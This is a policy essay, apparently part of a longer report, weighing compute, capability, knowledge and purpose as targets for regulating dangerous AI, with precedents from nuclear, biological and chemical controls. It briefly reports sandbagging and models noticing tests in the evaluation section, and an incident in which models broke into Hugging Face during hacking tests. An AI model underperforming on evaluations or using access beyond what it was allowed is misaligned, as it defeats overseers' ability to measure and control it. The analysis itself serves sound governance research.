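The trial is weaker evidence of safety than its headline result implies. So few people finished that it could have detected only a very large effect. Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five in the other group, but even if ten in the AI group had done so, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The range for the pooled estimate includes both the possibility that AI modestly hindered participants and the possibility that it helped them a lot. The participants also used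 models from mid-2025, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have become much better since then.

A small uplift can also matter. In the formula N × (p₁ − p₀) × H, a 1.4-fold increase in a tiny chance of success adds very little to the expected number of successes if only a few people try. But the harm H from a pandemic may be so large that a government would still want to prevent that increase.

Developers can fairly reply that they don't treat a written test as proof of uplift. Google calls its tests "early warning evaluations" and follows a worrying result with expert analysis. Anthropic applied safeguards to Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out uplift, and the trial by Hong and colleagues doesn't rule it out either. Written tests are also quick and cheap enough to repeat for every model. A trial like Hong's takes months, and developers had moved on to newer models by the time it was published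 in February 2026.

### A failed test doesn't prove inability

Tests are much better at establishing the least a model can do than the most. Passing shows that the model can do the task, but failing may only show that it couldn't do it with the instructions, tools and time it was given.

Chance also makes it harder to judge whether a model has a dangerous capability. Mythos Preview completed the simulated network attack in 30% of its attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 26%, because a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. Ten failures therefore don't rule out an ability that a patient attacker would find very useful.

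A test can also miss an ability if the model's budget is too small. In one of Anthropic's biology tests, on modelling and designing RNA sequences, Mythos 5.1 could use a million tokens, worth about $50, while human participants had two to three hours. *Review of the CB risk determination* estimates that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources, and asks Anthropic to show how the model's score changes with a larger budget.

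A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI lists sandbagging among its research areas. In describing the limits of its assessment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says that models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may notice tests more often, than Anthropic believes.

Google's framework has a good partial answer to the problem that outsiders may work much harder to draw out a dangerous ability than Google does to measure it. Google's testers try to give models the extra computing, tools and supporting software that an attacker might use. Google also sets "alert thresholds" below the level it is worried about, which leaves room for error.

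Anthropic changed the burden of proof in October 2024. Since then it has looked for an affirmative case that a model is far enough from a threshold, instead of waiting for the model to pass a fixed test. OpenAI reasons similarly. In August 2026, it concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it hadn't yet released, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

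This is a much safer way to use imperfect tests, but as models get better, developers will find it harder to rule out dangerous capabilities. They will increasingly impose safeguards because they are uncertain rather than because they have found a danger. Some of those safeguards will burden harmless work for no benefit, and nobody will know which ones.

### The ability exists before anyone measures it

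Unlike a compute threshold, a capability threshold can't apply before training begins, because the tests need a model. By the time a developer discovers a dangerous ability, the developer already has weights that somebody could steal, and its staff may be using the model.

Testing can cause harm too. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. Those models weren't on sale, so a rule that applied only at release would have applied too late to prevent the break-in.

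The usual remedy is a safety buffer, in which the developer acts when a model is still some distance below the threshold. Anthropic's original 2023 policy specified a sixfold buffer, but the company dropped the figure a year later because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. Google keeps a buffer without a fixed size and adjusts it if progress speeds up. Google also says it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a threshold (Google DeepMind, 2025), and in April 2026 it introduced lower "tracked" levels for less severe harms.

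A buffer works well if abilities improve smoothly, but Mythos Preview suggests they may not. If it was seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, a developer that had allowed for six months of ordinary progress would have overshot its buffer between one model and the next.

Developers can also act on a forecast. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November Anthropic declared that its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress had been met. The company based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. A day earlier, it had stated in the system card for Mythos 5.2, with some uncertainty, that that model did not meet the threshold.

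Acting on a forecast solves the timing problem, and Anthropic deserves some credit for triggering its own rule early. But this approach is harder to apply to weapons, because a developer can watch the speed of its own research every day but learns about biological or hacking ability only by running tests. A regulator would also have trouble enforcing a threshold that a company crosses when its own expectations change.

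### Defenders need the same ability

The hardest problem for this kind of target is dual use. If a developer somehow removed Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting flaws, Firefox's developers would lose some of the help that let them fix so many bugs. Because the skill grew out of general gains in coding and reasoning, removing it might also damage the model's ordinary programming.

Separating the discovery of flaws from their exploitation is of limited use. Defenders who receive hundreds of reports, 30% of them false, want to know which flaws are real and which to repair first, and a working exploit is the clearest proof that a flaw matters. A security team would therefore also want the exploit-writing skill that made Anthropic cautious.

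Developers reply that their thresholds don't require them to remove a capability. A model that crosses a threshold keeps it, and safeguards limit who can use it and for what. This is an advantage over a ban, but the safeguards still restrict some legitimate work because classifiers can't reliably recognise good intentions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Anthropic cut its biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% in August 2026, it continued to block dual-use work in virology and toxicology. Vaccine researchers need virology, and drug developers need toxicology. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites such researchers to apply for the less restricted version.

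Society loses more from restricting an ability when defenders can make good use of it. Google considers this in its framework when deciding how strongly to protect model weights. It argues that automated defence against hacking could compensate for a stolen model, so very expensive security probably isn't worthwhile, but that defences against some biological threats are difficult to build. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, while nobody can distribute a new vaccine that quickly. A strict threshold therefore makes more sense for biological weapons than for hacking, even if a model is equally skilled at both.

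That reasoning assumes the safeguards stay in place. Anthropic says it can't commit to its full recommendations for the industry unless others follow them, because a company that paused alone might let less careful competitors set the pace. Google's framework lets it rate a model's added risk as low if similarly capable models are already public with few protections. This makes sense for each company, since blocking a request achieves little when the user can take it elsewhere. But it means that one developer's careless release can lead others to loosen their safeguards.

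## Defining the target by dangerous knowledge

Under a capability threshold, developers leave a dangerous ability in the model and add safeguards. Some researchers would rather keep the model from learning the information that the ability depends on. A model without any knowledge of dangerous viruses can't explain them, however cleverly a user phrases the question.

Debates about dangerous knowledge cover two different things. One is knowledge inside a model that could help people cause harm, such as weapons-relevant biology, which a government would restrict by telling developers what not to teach a model. The other is knowledge of how to build powerful models, most of which is in researchers' heads, papers and code. To restrict that, a government would have to tell people what they may not study, publish or discuss. Governments were trying to control dangerous information long before language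 models existed, with mixed results.

### Restricted data and the hydrogen bomb article

The US Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, created a category called "restricted data". It covers all data about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. Normally an official has to decide that a document is secret, but restricted data is "born secret", meaning it is secret from the moment it exists. The government reads the Act as covering even an idea that a private citizen works out from published physics.

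The definition covered knowledge about power stations as well as bombs. Once the United States wanted a civilian nuclear industry, it had to declassify much of its reactor science.

In 1979 the government used the Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance. He had pieced the main principle together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. In *United States v. Progressive*, the government argued that even if the individual facts were public, Morland's combination of them was restricted. A federal judge blocked publication in March, although he accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide.

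In September, while the magazine was appealing, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained much the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. No higher court ruled on whether the government can make an idea secret from the moment someone thinks of it.

The government had restricted a combination of facts. If one outsider could combine them, others could too, so silencing Morland achieved little. But the article alone wasn't enough to build a hydrogen bomb, which also requires fissile material and a lot of difficult engineering.

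### Control lists for research and software

Biologists publish most of their work, so governments have tried to single out the riskiest projects instead of making a whole field secret. In March 2012, after two laboratories had made bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, the US government issued a policy on dual-use research of concern. It listed 15 pathogens and toxins, along with seven kinds of experimental result, such as making a disease more transmissible or resistant to vaccines. Agencies had to review any project they funded that matched both lists.

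In 2018, Canadian researchers working with a private company described how they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA. Critics worried that the work would make it easier to recreate smallpox. The American list included smallpox but not horsepox, and the policy wouldn't have applied to a privately funded project in Canada anyway. A 2024 revision covered many more pathogens but also meant more reviews of routine work.

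In 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls were worried about companies selling spying tools to repressive governments, so they added an entry on "intrusion software" to their list. The term meant software that evades a device's monitoring or defeats its protections to extract data or run an outsider's instructions. The entry restricted the systems that create, deliver or operate such software, and the technical know-how for developing it.

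Security researchers need much of the same know-how. To convince a foreign company that its product has a flaw, a researcher may send it a working exploit and an explanation. When the US Commerce Department proposed rules in 2015 to implement the entry, researchers and security companies objected that they would need export licences to report flaws or share defensive tools with colleagues abroad. The department shelved its draft, and the United States sought to renegotiate the entry with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. In December 2017 the members exempted people who share this know-how to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack.

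The revised entry is much better, but it depends on why someone is sharing the knowledge. The negotiators hadn't found a way to describe attackers' knowledge without also describing defenders' knowledge.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can control nearly all the text a language model learns from, while no government had such control over what Morland read. In data filtering, the developer uses a classifier to find dangerous passages in the training text, removes them, and pretrains the model on the rest.

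O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran one of the most thorough public tests of this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The models had the same design, but the team filtered their training text to different degrees. The target was "biothreat proxy knowledge", meaning biology related to weapons work but fairly harmless in itself.

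The filter had two stages:

1. A program searched each document for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". It kept any document with fewer than two of the listed terms, which was about 92% of the main training set.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and decided which ones really concerned the target topics and which were ordinary biology.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and threw out everything the word search had flagged. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

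When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they scored about as well as random guessing. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on ordinary multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

These models were not very capable, though. The team trained them only until they passed 50% on a standard test of this knowledge, and a person could score 46% on that test by always choosing the longest answer. The main results exclude questions that other models could answer correctly from the answer options alone. The experiment is good evidence that filtering can keep a modest model from learning a small amount of biology, but frontier models learn far more.

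The side effects of filtering are also hard to judge. The strict filter discarded 8.4% of the main training documents, many of them presumably harmless, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this could change a model in ways that standard tests miss. When they added documents with false information about biological threats, the filtered models' scores often rose, perhaps because even wrong biology made the models better at guessing.

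#### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic reported its own test in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, August 2025). It trained pairs of models, one on unfiltered text and one on text filtered to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing gets 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance. Scores in science, code and prose didn't fall significantly.

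That is a small effect on a model that knew little to begin with. The more useful result may be how hard it is to recognise dangerous text. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on AI-written examples, and a large model with detailed instructions did best. But when they added it to their filter as a second check on real training documents, the filter stopped working, and a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained with no filtering.

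Filtering also seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because scientific facts are precise and a model can learn them only from the few documents that contain them, whereas a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on any particular fact. If they're right, filtering is better suited to weapons science than to most other things people dislike in models.

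Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. O'Brien and colleagues observed in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data for harmful content, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they tested the result.

#### Filtering word by word

Removing whole documents is crude, because a long article on farming may contain one dangerous paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead removed individual tokens. Their classifier has to use context, since the word "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and tried to remove it while preserving the rest of biology.

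The largest model had 1.8 billion weights. After token filtering, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. They did slightly worse in biology and no worse in other subjects.

That small loss in biology makes the model less useful for ordinary work in a neighbouring subject. Medicine is an extreme example, because few people would want a public chatbot that knows no medicine. Vaccine researchers feel much the same about virology.

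### Removable modules and unlearning

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) describes a way to serve those researchers without training a second model. The method, GRAM, adds a small group of extra weights, called a module, for each dual-use subject. When the model trains on virology papers, training always updates the virology module but updates the general weights only some of the time or not at all, so most of the virology knowledge ends up in the module. The developer can then delete the module from the public version and keep it in the version for a trusted laboratory.

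Roland and colleagues tried this on a model with 800 million weights and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module removed about as much knowledge as filtering would have. Since each of the four modules can be kept or deleted, one training run produces 16 versions of the model, each of which would otherwise need its own run.

GRAM did especially well when the labels were incomplete, which matters because nobody can label an internet's worth of text perfectly. With half the labels missing, a model trained on filtered data could still predict the restricted text as well as an ordinary model that was 85% of the way through training. GRAM with its modules deleted matched an ordinary model that was 60% of the way through. Unlabelled virology text seems to collect in the virology module once that module begins to specialise.

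With GRAM, Anthropic's Fable and Mythos could differ in knowledge as well as safeguards, so a user who tricked the public version into answering would get a poor answer. But Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results preliminary and says the company has not used GRAM in any production model. It also warns that some dual-use abilities may be so closely tied to general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

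Developers can also try to remove knowledge after training, a process researchers call unlearning. They adjust the model's weights so that it does badly on the unwanted subject but as well as before on everything else. This takes far less compute than pretraining the model again, but it is often unclear whether it removes the knowledge or only suppresses it in the model's outputs.

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a method that cut one small model's compliance with hazardous requests by 91% but barely changed its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hacking, which fell from 49.3% to 48.0%. The paper concludes that the method mostly steers the model towards refusing and doesn't erase the underlying facts. A regulator who tested the model only with hazardous requests would wrongly conclude that it had lost the knowledge.

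People can often restore knowledge that a developer has removed from a model, as *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) and other studies report.

### A control list for biological data

Each developer decides whether to filter its training data, and one that doesn't can train on whatever is public. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes restricting the most dangerous data before any developer can get it. It defines five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and would have no restrictions. Level 1 includes the genetic sequences of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Level 4 covers data on changes that make a potential pandemic virus spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity.

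Approved scientists could still work with the restricted data. They would analyze the most sensitive data by running their software on a secure computer system, and take away only checked results. Governments would lift the restrictions on a pathogen during a serious outbreak, when fast data sharing saves lives.

The proposal avoids one of the mistakes in the *Progressive* case because it focuses on new data and doesn't try to make public facts secret again. It also sorts data by what a model could learn from it, so data on a close relative of a listed virus wouldn't be exempt just because the virus has a different name. Somebody would still have to turn phrases like "reasonably anticipated" into rules that a laboratory can apply.

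Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the framework assumes a model needs data on a subject to become good at it. They write that the framework "would require revision" if models can generalise well enough from other data.

### The inference argument

That assumption is what critics of knowledge controls attack. Their argument has three steps:

1. People assemble dangerous knowledge mostly from harmless parts.
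2. A model that reasons well can infer whatever is missing, or look it up.
3. Removing knowledge therefore achieves less and less as models improve.

If the argument works, knowledge is a poor control target for exactly the models that governments worry about most.

#### Harmless parts

Morland's article supports the first step, since he wrote it without secret documents. *Position* (2026), a paper on controlling what AI models can do, lists two related open challenges for the field: knowledge is dual use, and models can combine familiar pieces in new ways.

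Models also learn from small amounts of text on a subject. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English web pages, some of which quoted a few words of French. Researchers could still get it to produce basic French.

*Deep Ignorance* suggests that the first step is too strong for individual facts. Removing 8.4% of the documents brought the models' scores down to the level of guessing, which shouldn't have happened if the relevant biology were spread thinly through harmless text. But each test question covered only one fact, and a plan to cause harm combines many facts, most of which would pass any sensible filter. So we can't yet conclude much about plans.

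#### Looking it up

The second step contains two claims, and the one about looking things up has stronger support. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested their models with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract. A model's lack of knowledge therefore protects little if the model can find the answer on the web.

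O'Brien and colleagues reply that in such a case the model adds little, because the user could have searched the web directly. This is partly right, since finding a paper is easy. But a beginner may not understand the paper, and a model that can explain it and apply it to their situation adds quite a lot.

A better reply works for closed models but not open ones. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of Roland and colleagues' summary of GRAM asked whether removing knowledge stays useful once models can re-derive it. The answer was that a user who wants a model to learn virology on the spot has to give it a lot of virology, and the developer can notice this and step in before the model produces anything dangerous. Rathi and Radford make a similar point, also limited to closed models. They expect that a model with gaps in its knowledge would have to reason at length about the missing subject, which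 gives a monitoring system more to detect.

#### Working it out

Some dangerous knowledge can be inferred. In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked a few physicists with new doctorates and no access to weapons secrets to design an atomic bomb. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory's experts considered credible. They could do this because much of bomb design follows from published physics.

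Biology is harder to work out by reasoning alone. Bloomfield and colleagues note that cells and organisms are so complex and noisy that it is difficult to predict from a virus's genes how easily it will spread or how ill it will make people. To learn such facts, even a brilliant reasoner may have to run an experiment or find someone else's results. Bloomfield and colleagues also mention some evidence against their view, since several models already predict how well a virus will function from genetic sequences alone.

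The most direct test so far used protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins much as chatbots learn from text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained these models with and without viral proteins. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting them but largely unchanged on other proteins. When the team removed only some families of virus, predictions got worse mostly for those families, so the models had not readily inferred the missing families from the ones they had seen.

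This is encouraging for Bloomfield's proposal, but these are narrow models that fill in gaps in sequences. They can't read a textbook, form a hypothesis or write a program to test it. OpenAI's GPT-6 can do all of these, and it designed working proteins through reasoning and code. But GPT-6 was presumably trained on an enormous amount of biology, so its result doesn't show what a model could infer without that knowledge. A proper test of the inference argument would filter a frontier model's training data and measure how much of the missing knowledge the model could reconstruct, and no developer has published such an experiment.

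#### Do bigger models make filtering useless?

So far, researchers have found that filtering works better on bigger models, not worse as the argument's last step implies. Rathi and Radford saw the effect of filtering grow with every increase in size up to 1.8 billion weights. Roland and colleagues found the same up to 5 billion, as did Maiwald and colleagues for protein models up to 3 billion.

Roland and colleagues suggest an explanation. A small model's progress on virology papers comes mostly from learning how English and scientific writing work, which it can learn from any text. A larger model has already learned these general patterns, so more of its further progress depends on virology itself, which the filtered model is not trained on.

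The researchers compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size, and the gap between the two can widen even as the filtered model becomes more capable. One of Maiwald's tests measured how well a model's predictions about mutations in viral proteins matched laboratory results, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. From the smallest model to the largest, the unfiltered score rose by 0.196 and the filtered score by 0.071, so the gap grew by 0.125. A government worried about what an attacker can do with a model cares more about the filtered model's improvement than about the gap.

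The models in these studies are also tiny by current standards. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, or from a handful it finds with a search tool. They call for tests on much bigger models.

The third step is therefore unproven, and the data so far count against it. It remains plausible for models that can reason for hours and use the internet, but none of these studies tested such models.

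#### Detail and hands-on skill

Defenders of knowledge controls also reply that general reasoning isn't enough to cause a catastrophe, because an attacker also needs hard-to-find details and hands-on skill. The physicists at Livermore designed a bomb on paper but didn't build one. In Hong and colleagues' trial, AI models from mid-2025 gave novices no significant advantage in completing a core set of laboratory tasks.

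Collecting the right information also takes effort. O'Brien and colleagues note that the public collection they used, a set of questions and documents about hazardous knowledge, cost more than $200,000 to make, even though it contains only fairly harmless material. They expect a truly dangerous collection to require scarcer expertise, but they say nobody has a good understanding of how effort relates to danger.

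The point about details is a good reason to keep obscure information out of models. If an attacker lacks a particular measurement from an obscure report, a model that has never seen the report can't supply it or work it out by reasoning. The point about hands-on skill weakens the case for filtering, because it suggests that facts were never the main obstacle. If an attacker fails because their cell cultures keep dying, removing virology papers from a model may matter less than whether the model can diagnose the problem from a photograph. That diagnosis draws on ordinary laboratory knowledge, which no filter aimed at weapons would remove.

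Dangerous knowledge is an even worse target when the aim is to contain hacking. Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview gained its hacking skill through general improvements in coding and reasoning, and a model can look for how a program fails in the program itself. Knowledge is a better target in biology because the dangerous facts come from experiments and many of them are rare.

### Knowledge of how to build powerful models

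A government might also want to contain the knowledge of how to make models more capable, since better methods weaken any limit on chips.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) starts from this problem. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. He had previously helped to draft an international agreement to halt it, which would restrict research as well as chips. The paper lists 28 possible ways for countries to check that others are complying, including whistleblower rewards, search warrants, resident auditors and automated review of a company's code.

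Scher deliberately leaves open which research the agreement would ban, and this may be the hardest part to decide. The agreement is aimed at research likely to advance frontier AI, and possibly at methods that would help people evade it, such as ways to spread training across many small sites. But a method that lowers the cost of training a medical model also lowers the cost of training a dangerous one. Researchers also don't always know what their work will lead to. The Transformer, the design behind almost all large language models, came from a 2017 paper mainly about machine translation, and a censor looking for dangerous research that year would probably have let it through. When discussing whether researchers should register their plans in advance, Scher notes that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict.

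Even a good list would be difficult to enforce. Scher writes that algorithmic secrets are "often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure". A company can restrict access to a model's weights, which are a large file, but an engineer can memorise the idea behind a better training method and explain it to a new employer.

Researchers can also often test such ideas with little computing power. Scher cites a study of the methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half were developed with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

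Three things make the task less hopeless. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need to test them on large clusters, which monitors are more likely to notice. Few people can advance the frontier; Scher's estimates run from thousands to tens of millions, depending on whom he counts, and he considers tens of thousands reasonable. Most people also obey the law, and he guesses that criminalising the research would cut effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls this figure speculative.

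Scher cites the Atomic Energy Act's born-secret rule as a precedent, but such a rule would be much harder to apply to AI. Nuclear weapons research began inside a secret government project, and anyone who learned its results still needed fissile material to build a bomb. Much AI research began in the open, and universities and companies in many countries already employ people who understand it. Secrecy could slow the spread of future methods but not of current ones, which are in textbooks. A rule broad enough to be effective would also restrict much ordinary computer science, and Scher warns that governments could misuse the enforcement methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

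People who want to slow AI down disagree about whether secrecy is the right policy. The Plan A proposal, for instance, calls for publishing advances in algorithms and relying on monitoring of computers. Publishing a method removes the advantage of hoarding it, but also helps anyone with a hidden computing cluster.

One of Scher's suggestions combines the two kinds of dangerous knowledge. An agreement could require that computer code make up no more than 5% of a new model's training data, and that the model score below a set level on tests of AI research skill. This data filtering would have a different aim, to keep models from learning how to build better models. It would also make them much worse at programming, one of their main uses. A low test score wouldn't prove that a model lacked the skill, because, as Scher accepts, nobody can currently establish the upper limit of a model's abilities.

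The aim is understandable, because AI systems may soon do most AI research. Today, a secret project needs both experts and chips, and experts can refuse, resign or inform on their employers. Scher points out that once a model can do the experts' work, the project needs only chips. Anyone with the weights could run copies of the model on as many chips as they could hide, so governments would mainly have to find the chips.

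## Defining the target by purpose, user or developer

Rules can target people rather than the technology by restricting what they use AI for, who may use it, or which companies may build it and how. Compute, capability and knowledge are features of the technology, and none of them distinguishes a chemist from a poisoner. Vaynman and Volpe similarly focused on use when they advised states to manage what a country does with AI rather than what it possesses.

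### How the chemical weapons treaty restricts a purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, couldn't ban all toxic chemicals without closing factories that need them, and a list of known weapons would have missed any poison invented later.

They solved both problems with the general purpose criterion. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, publishes the treaty text on its website. The text defines toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Even then, the types and quantities must fit the purpose. The treaty permits peaceful uses such as industry, farming, research and medicine. It also permits protection against chemical weapons, military uses that don't depend on toxicity, and law enforcement.

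The default is therefore prohibition, and the holder of a chemical needs a legitimate reason to have it. The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, but these determine only what inspectors check, not what counts as a chemical weapon (OPCW, 2019). Chlorine isn't on any of them because so many industries use it, but someone who releases it to kill people has still used a chemical weapon. Likewise, anyone who made one of the drug-discovery software's proposed molecules as a poison would have made a chemical weapon, even though many of those molecules aren't on any official watchlist. Defining the target by purpose therefore has a big advantage over most of the AI rules considered so far, which go out of date as the technology changes.

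#### Phosgene, from factory to inspector

*Phosgene*, a British government guidance page, describes a gas that armies used in the First World War and that factories now use to make plastics, dyes, insecticides and medicines. The EU produces more than 10,000 tonnes a year. Phosgene is on Schedule 3, the list with the lightest checks.

Suppose a factory makes 5,000 tonnes of phosgene a year and turns it into polycarbonate, a hard, clear plastic. The rules below on declarations, inspections and exports come from the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

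1. Making plastic is an industrial purpose, so the treaty permits it.
2. The quantity has to fit. A tonne of polycarbonate takes about 0.39 tonnes of phosgene, so 5,000 tonnes should yield about 12,800 tonnes of plastic. If the factory made only 10,000 tonnes, it used 3,900 tonnes of phosgene and somebody should explain what happened to the other 1,100.
3. Because the factory makes more than 30 tonnes, its government must declare the site every year, along with the purpose and approximate amount of production.
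4. Because it makes more than 200 tonnes, inspectors may select it at random. They give at least 120 hours' notice, normally stay for no more than 24 hours, and check that the declaration is accurate and that the plant isn't making anything from Schedule 1, the list of the most dangerous chemicals.
5. If the country exports phosgene to a state outside the treaty, it must first get a certificate that names the final users and uses and rules out resale.

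These routine checks could easily miss the 1,100 tonnes. The declaration gives output only as a range, here 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, and inspectors see the factory's records only if its government agrees. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* describes routine inspections as "cooperative events". If one member suspects another of cheating, it can demand a challenge inspection of any site at very short notice, and the suspected country has no right to refuse. But no member demanded one in the treaty's first 25 years.

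A determined government can also break the rules and accept the consequences. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) gives the example of Syria, which used chemical weapons, failed to comply with inspections and lost some of its membership rights.

The convention seems to work better against amateurs, but perhaps for a different reason. *The Sarin shortcut* (2025), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that there are no publicly documented amateur attempts to make nerve agents because the ingredients are scarce and policed, not because amateurs lack chemistry knowledge. (The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the sarin it used to kill people in the Tokyo subway in 1995, but it had trained chemists and a purpose-built plant.) If so, the rule about purpose gets much of its force from control over physical substances. Without anything scarce to police, a government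 can punish an attacker afterwards but is less likely to stop one.

### Purpose, quantity and declaration for a model

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends the convention as a precedent for AI because it works even where harmful use is hard to distinguish from legitimate use. The Hoover Institution is more doubtful, arguing that states could clearly identify and ban chemical agents, while AI is a collection of dual-use technologies. The contrast is less sharp than this, because states can clearly identify phosgene and the convention still can't ban it outright.

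The bigger difficulty is in translating the treaty's three main tools.

Rules about purpose are easy to write, and developers' terms of use already forbid using a model to build weapons or break into other people's computers. But while the phosgene factory has one operator, who declares one main purpose for a year's output, a popular model receives an enormous number of requests, each with its own purpose. Users can also lie about their purpose in any request.

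The requirement that type and quantity fit the purpose is more promising, at least for type. A translation agency doesn't need a model that writes working attacks on software, so a developer could withhold that ability without asking about the agency's motives. Quantity is harder to apply to AI, because an army needs tonnes of phosgene, whereas a single good answer could be enough for somebody designing a weapon. It would be a better signal for hacking, since a hospital that asks for attacks on thousands of computers it doesn't own has clearly gone beyond protecting its own network.

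A developer could declare each year which customers have a version with fewer safeguards, what they use it for and how much they use it. Inspectors could then compare a sample of the logs with the declared purpose. Unlike a gas sample, the logs would expose patients' records and trade secrets to the inspectors. This approach works only if the model runs on a server where somebody keeps logs.

### Weaponization by intent or by capability

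Gupta and Reddie, who criticised compute thresholds for lacking a clear account of the harm, count an AI system as weaponized if somebody intentionally uses it to cause harm or if it has the "objective immediate capability" to do so. The harm may be physical, digital or psychological. Giving one side an asymmetric advantage in a conflict also counts, as does materially helping with any of this.

The part about intent resembles the chemical weapons treaty, and distinguishes a terrorist from a toxicology researcher. Gupta and Reddie add the part about capability because intent is difficult to prove and a rule based on it does too little to prevent attacks. So a system that can design new pathogens, or write attacks that exploit unknown software flaws, qualifies whatever its developer intended.

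The word "immediate" is meant to protect ordinary research. A system counts as weaponized only if it could do harm now or after changes that take little work. For example, a model that monitors crops might be turned into one that finds military targets, but it isn't weaponized if this would take substantial retraining or redesign.

That limit exempts the crop model, but only while retraining is expensive. As AI takes over more programming, retraining could become cheap enough for the same crop model to count as "weaponized" without anyone changing it. The limit doesn't exempt the drug-discovery software, whose owners only had to reward toxicity where they had previously penalised it, or Claude Mythos Preview, which could already build complete attacks. Under the definition, Mythos Preview was weaponized even while Firefox's developers were using it to repair their browser.

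So the second half brings the dual-use problem back. The chemical weapons treaty avoids this problem by applying its exception to every toxic chemical. It even lets laboratories make small amounts of nerve agent to test gas masks. Gupta and Reddie's capability test has no such exception for legitimate holders.

They could reply that they aren't proposing to ban everything that meets the definition. They want independent testers to measure dangerous abilities and governments to base export and disclosure rules on the results. In the cyber test, a model would attack deliberately flawed programs in an isolated environment, and testers would record how often and how quickly it succeeded. They also write that the definition can exclude a large model with benign uses if there is no credible way to misuse it. But there is always a credible way to misuse a general model that writes software attacks.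 The second half of the definition then becomes another capability threshold, and someone still has to decide who may use a model that crosses it.

### Project Glasswing

Under staged access, a developer gives a powerful ability first to people it trusts, and to others later or never. Anthropic tried this on a large scale with Project Glasswing, which it launched on 7 April 2026 to let defenders, but not the public, use Mythos Preview.

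Anthropic's named launch partners include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, plus $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who wouldn't use them safely. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes the aim as letting the members find and repair flaws before Mythos Preview, or a model like it, became widely available.

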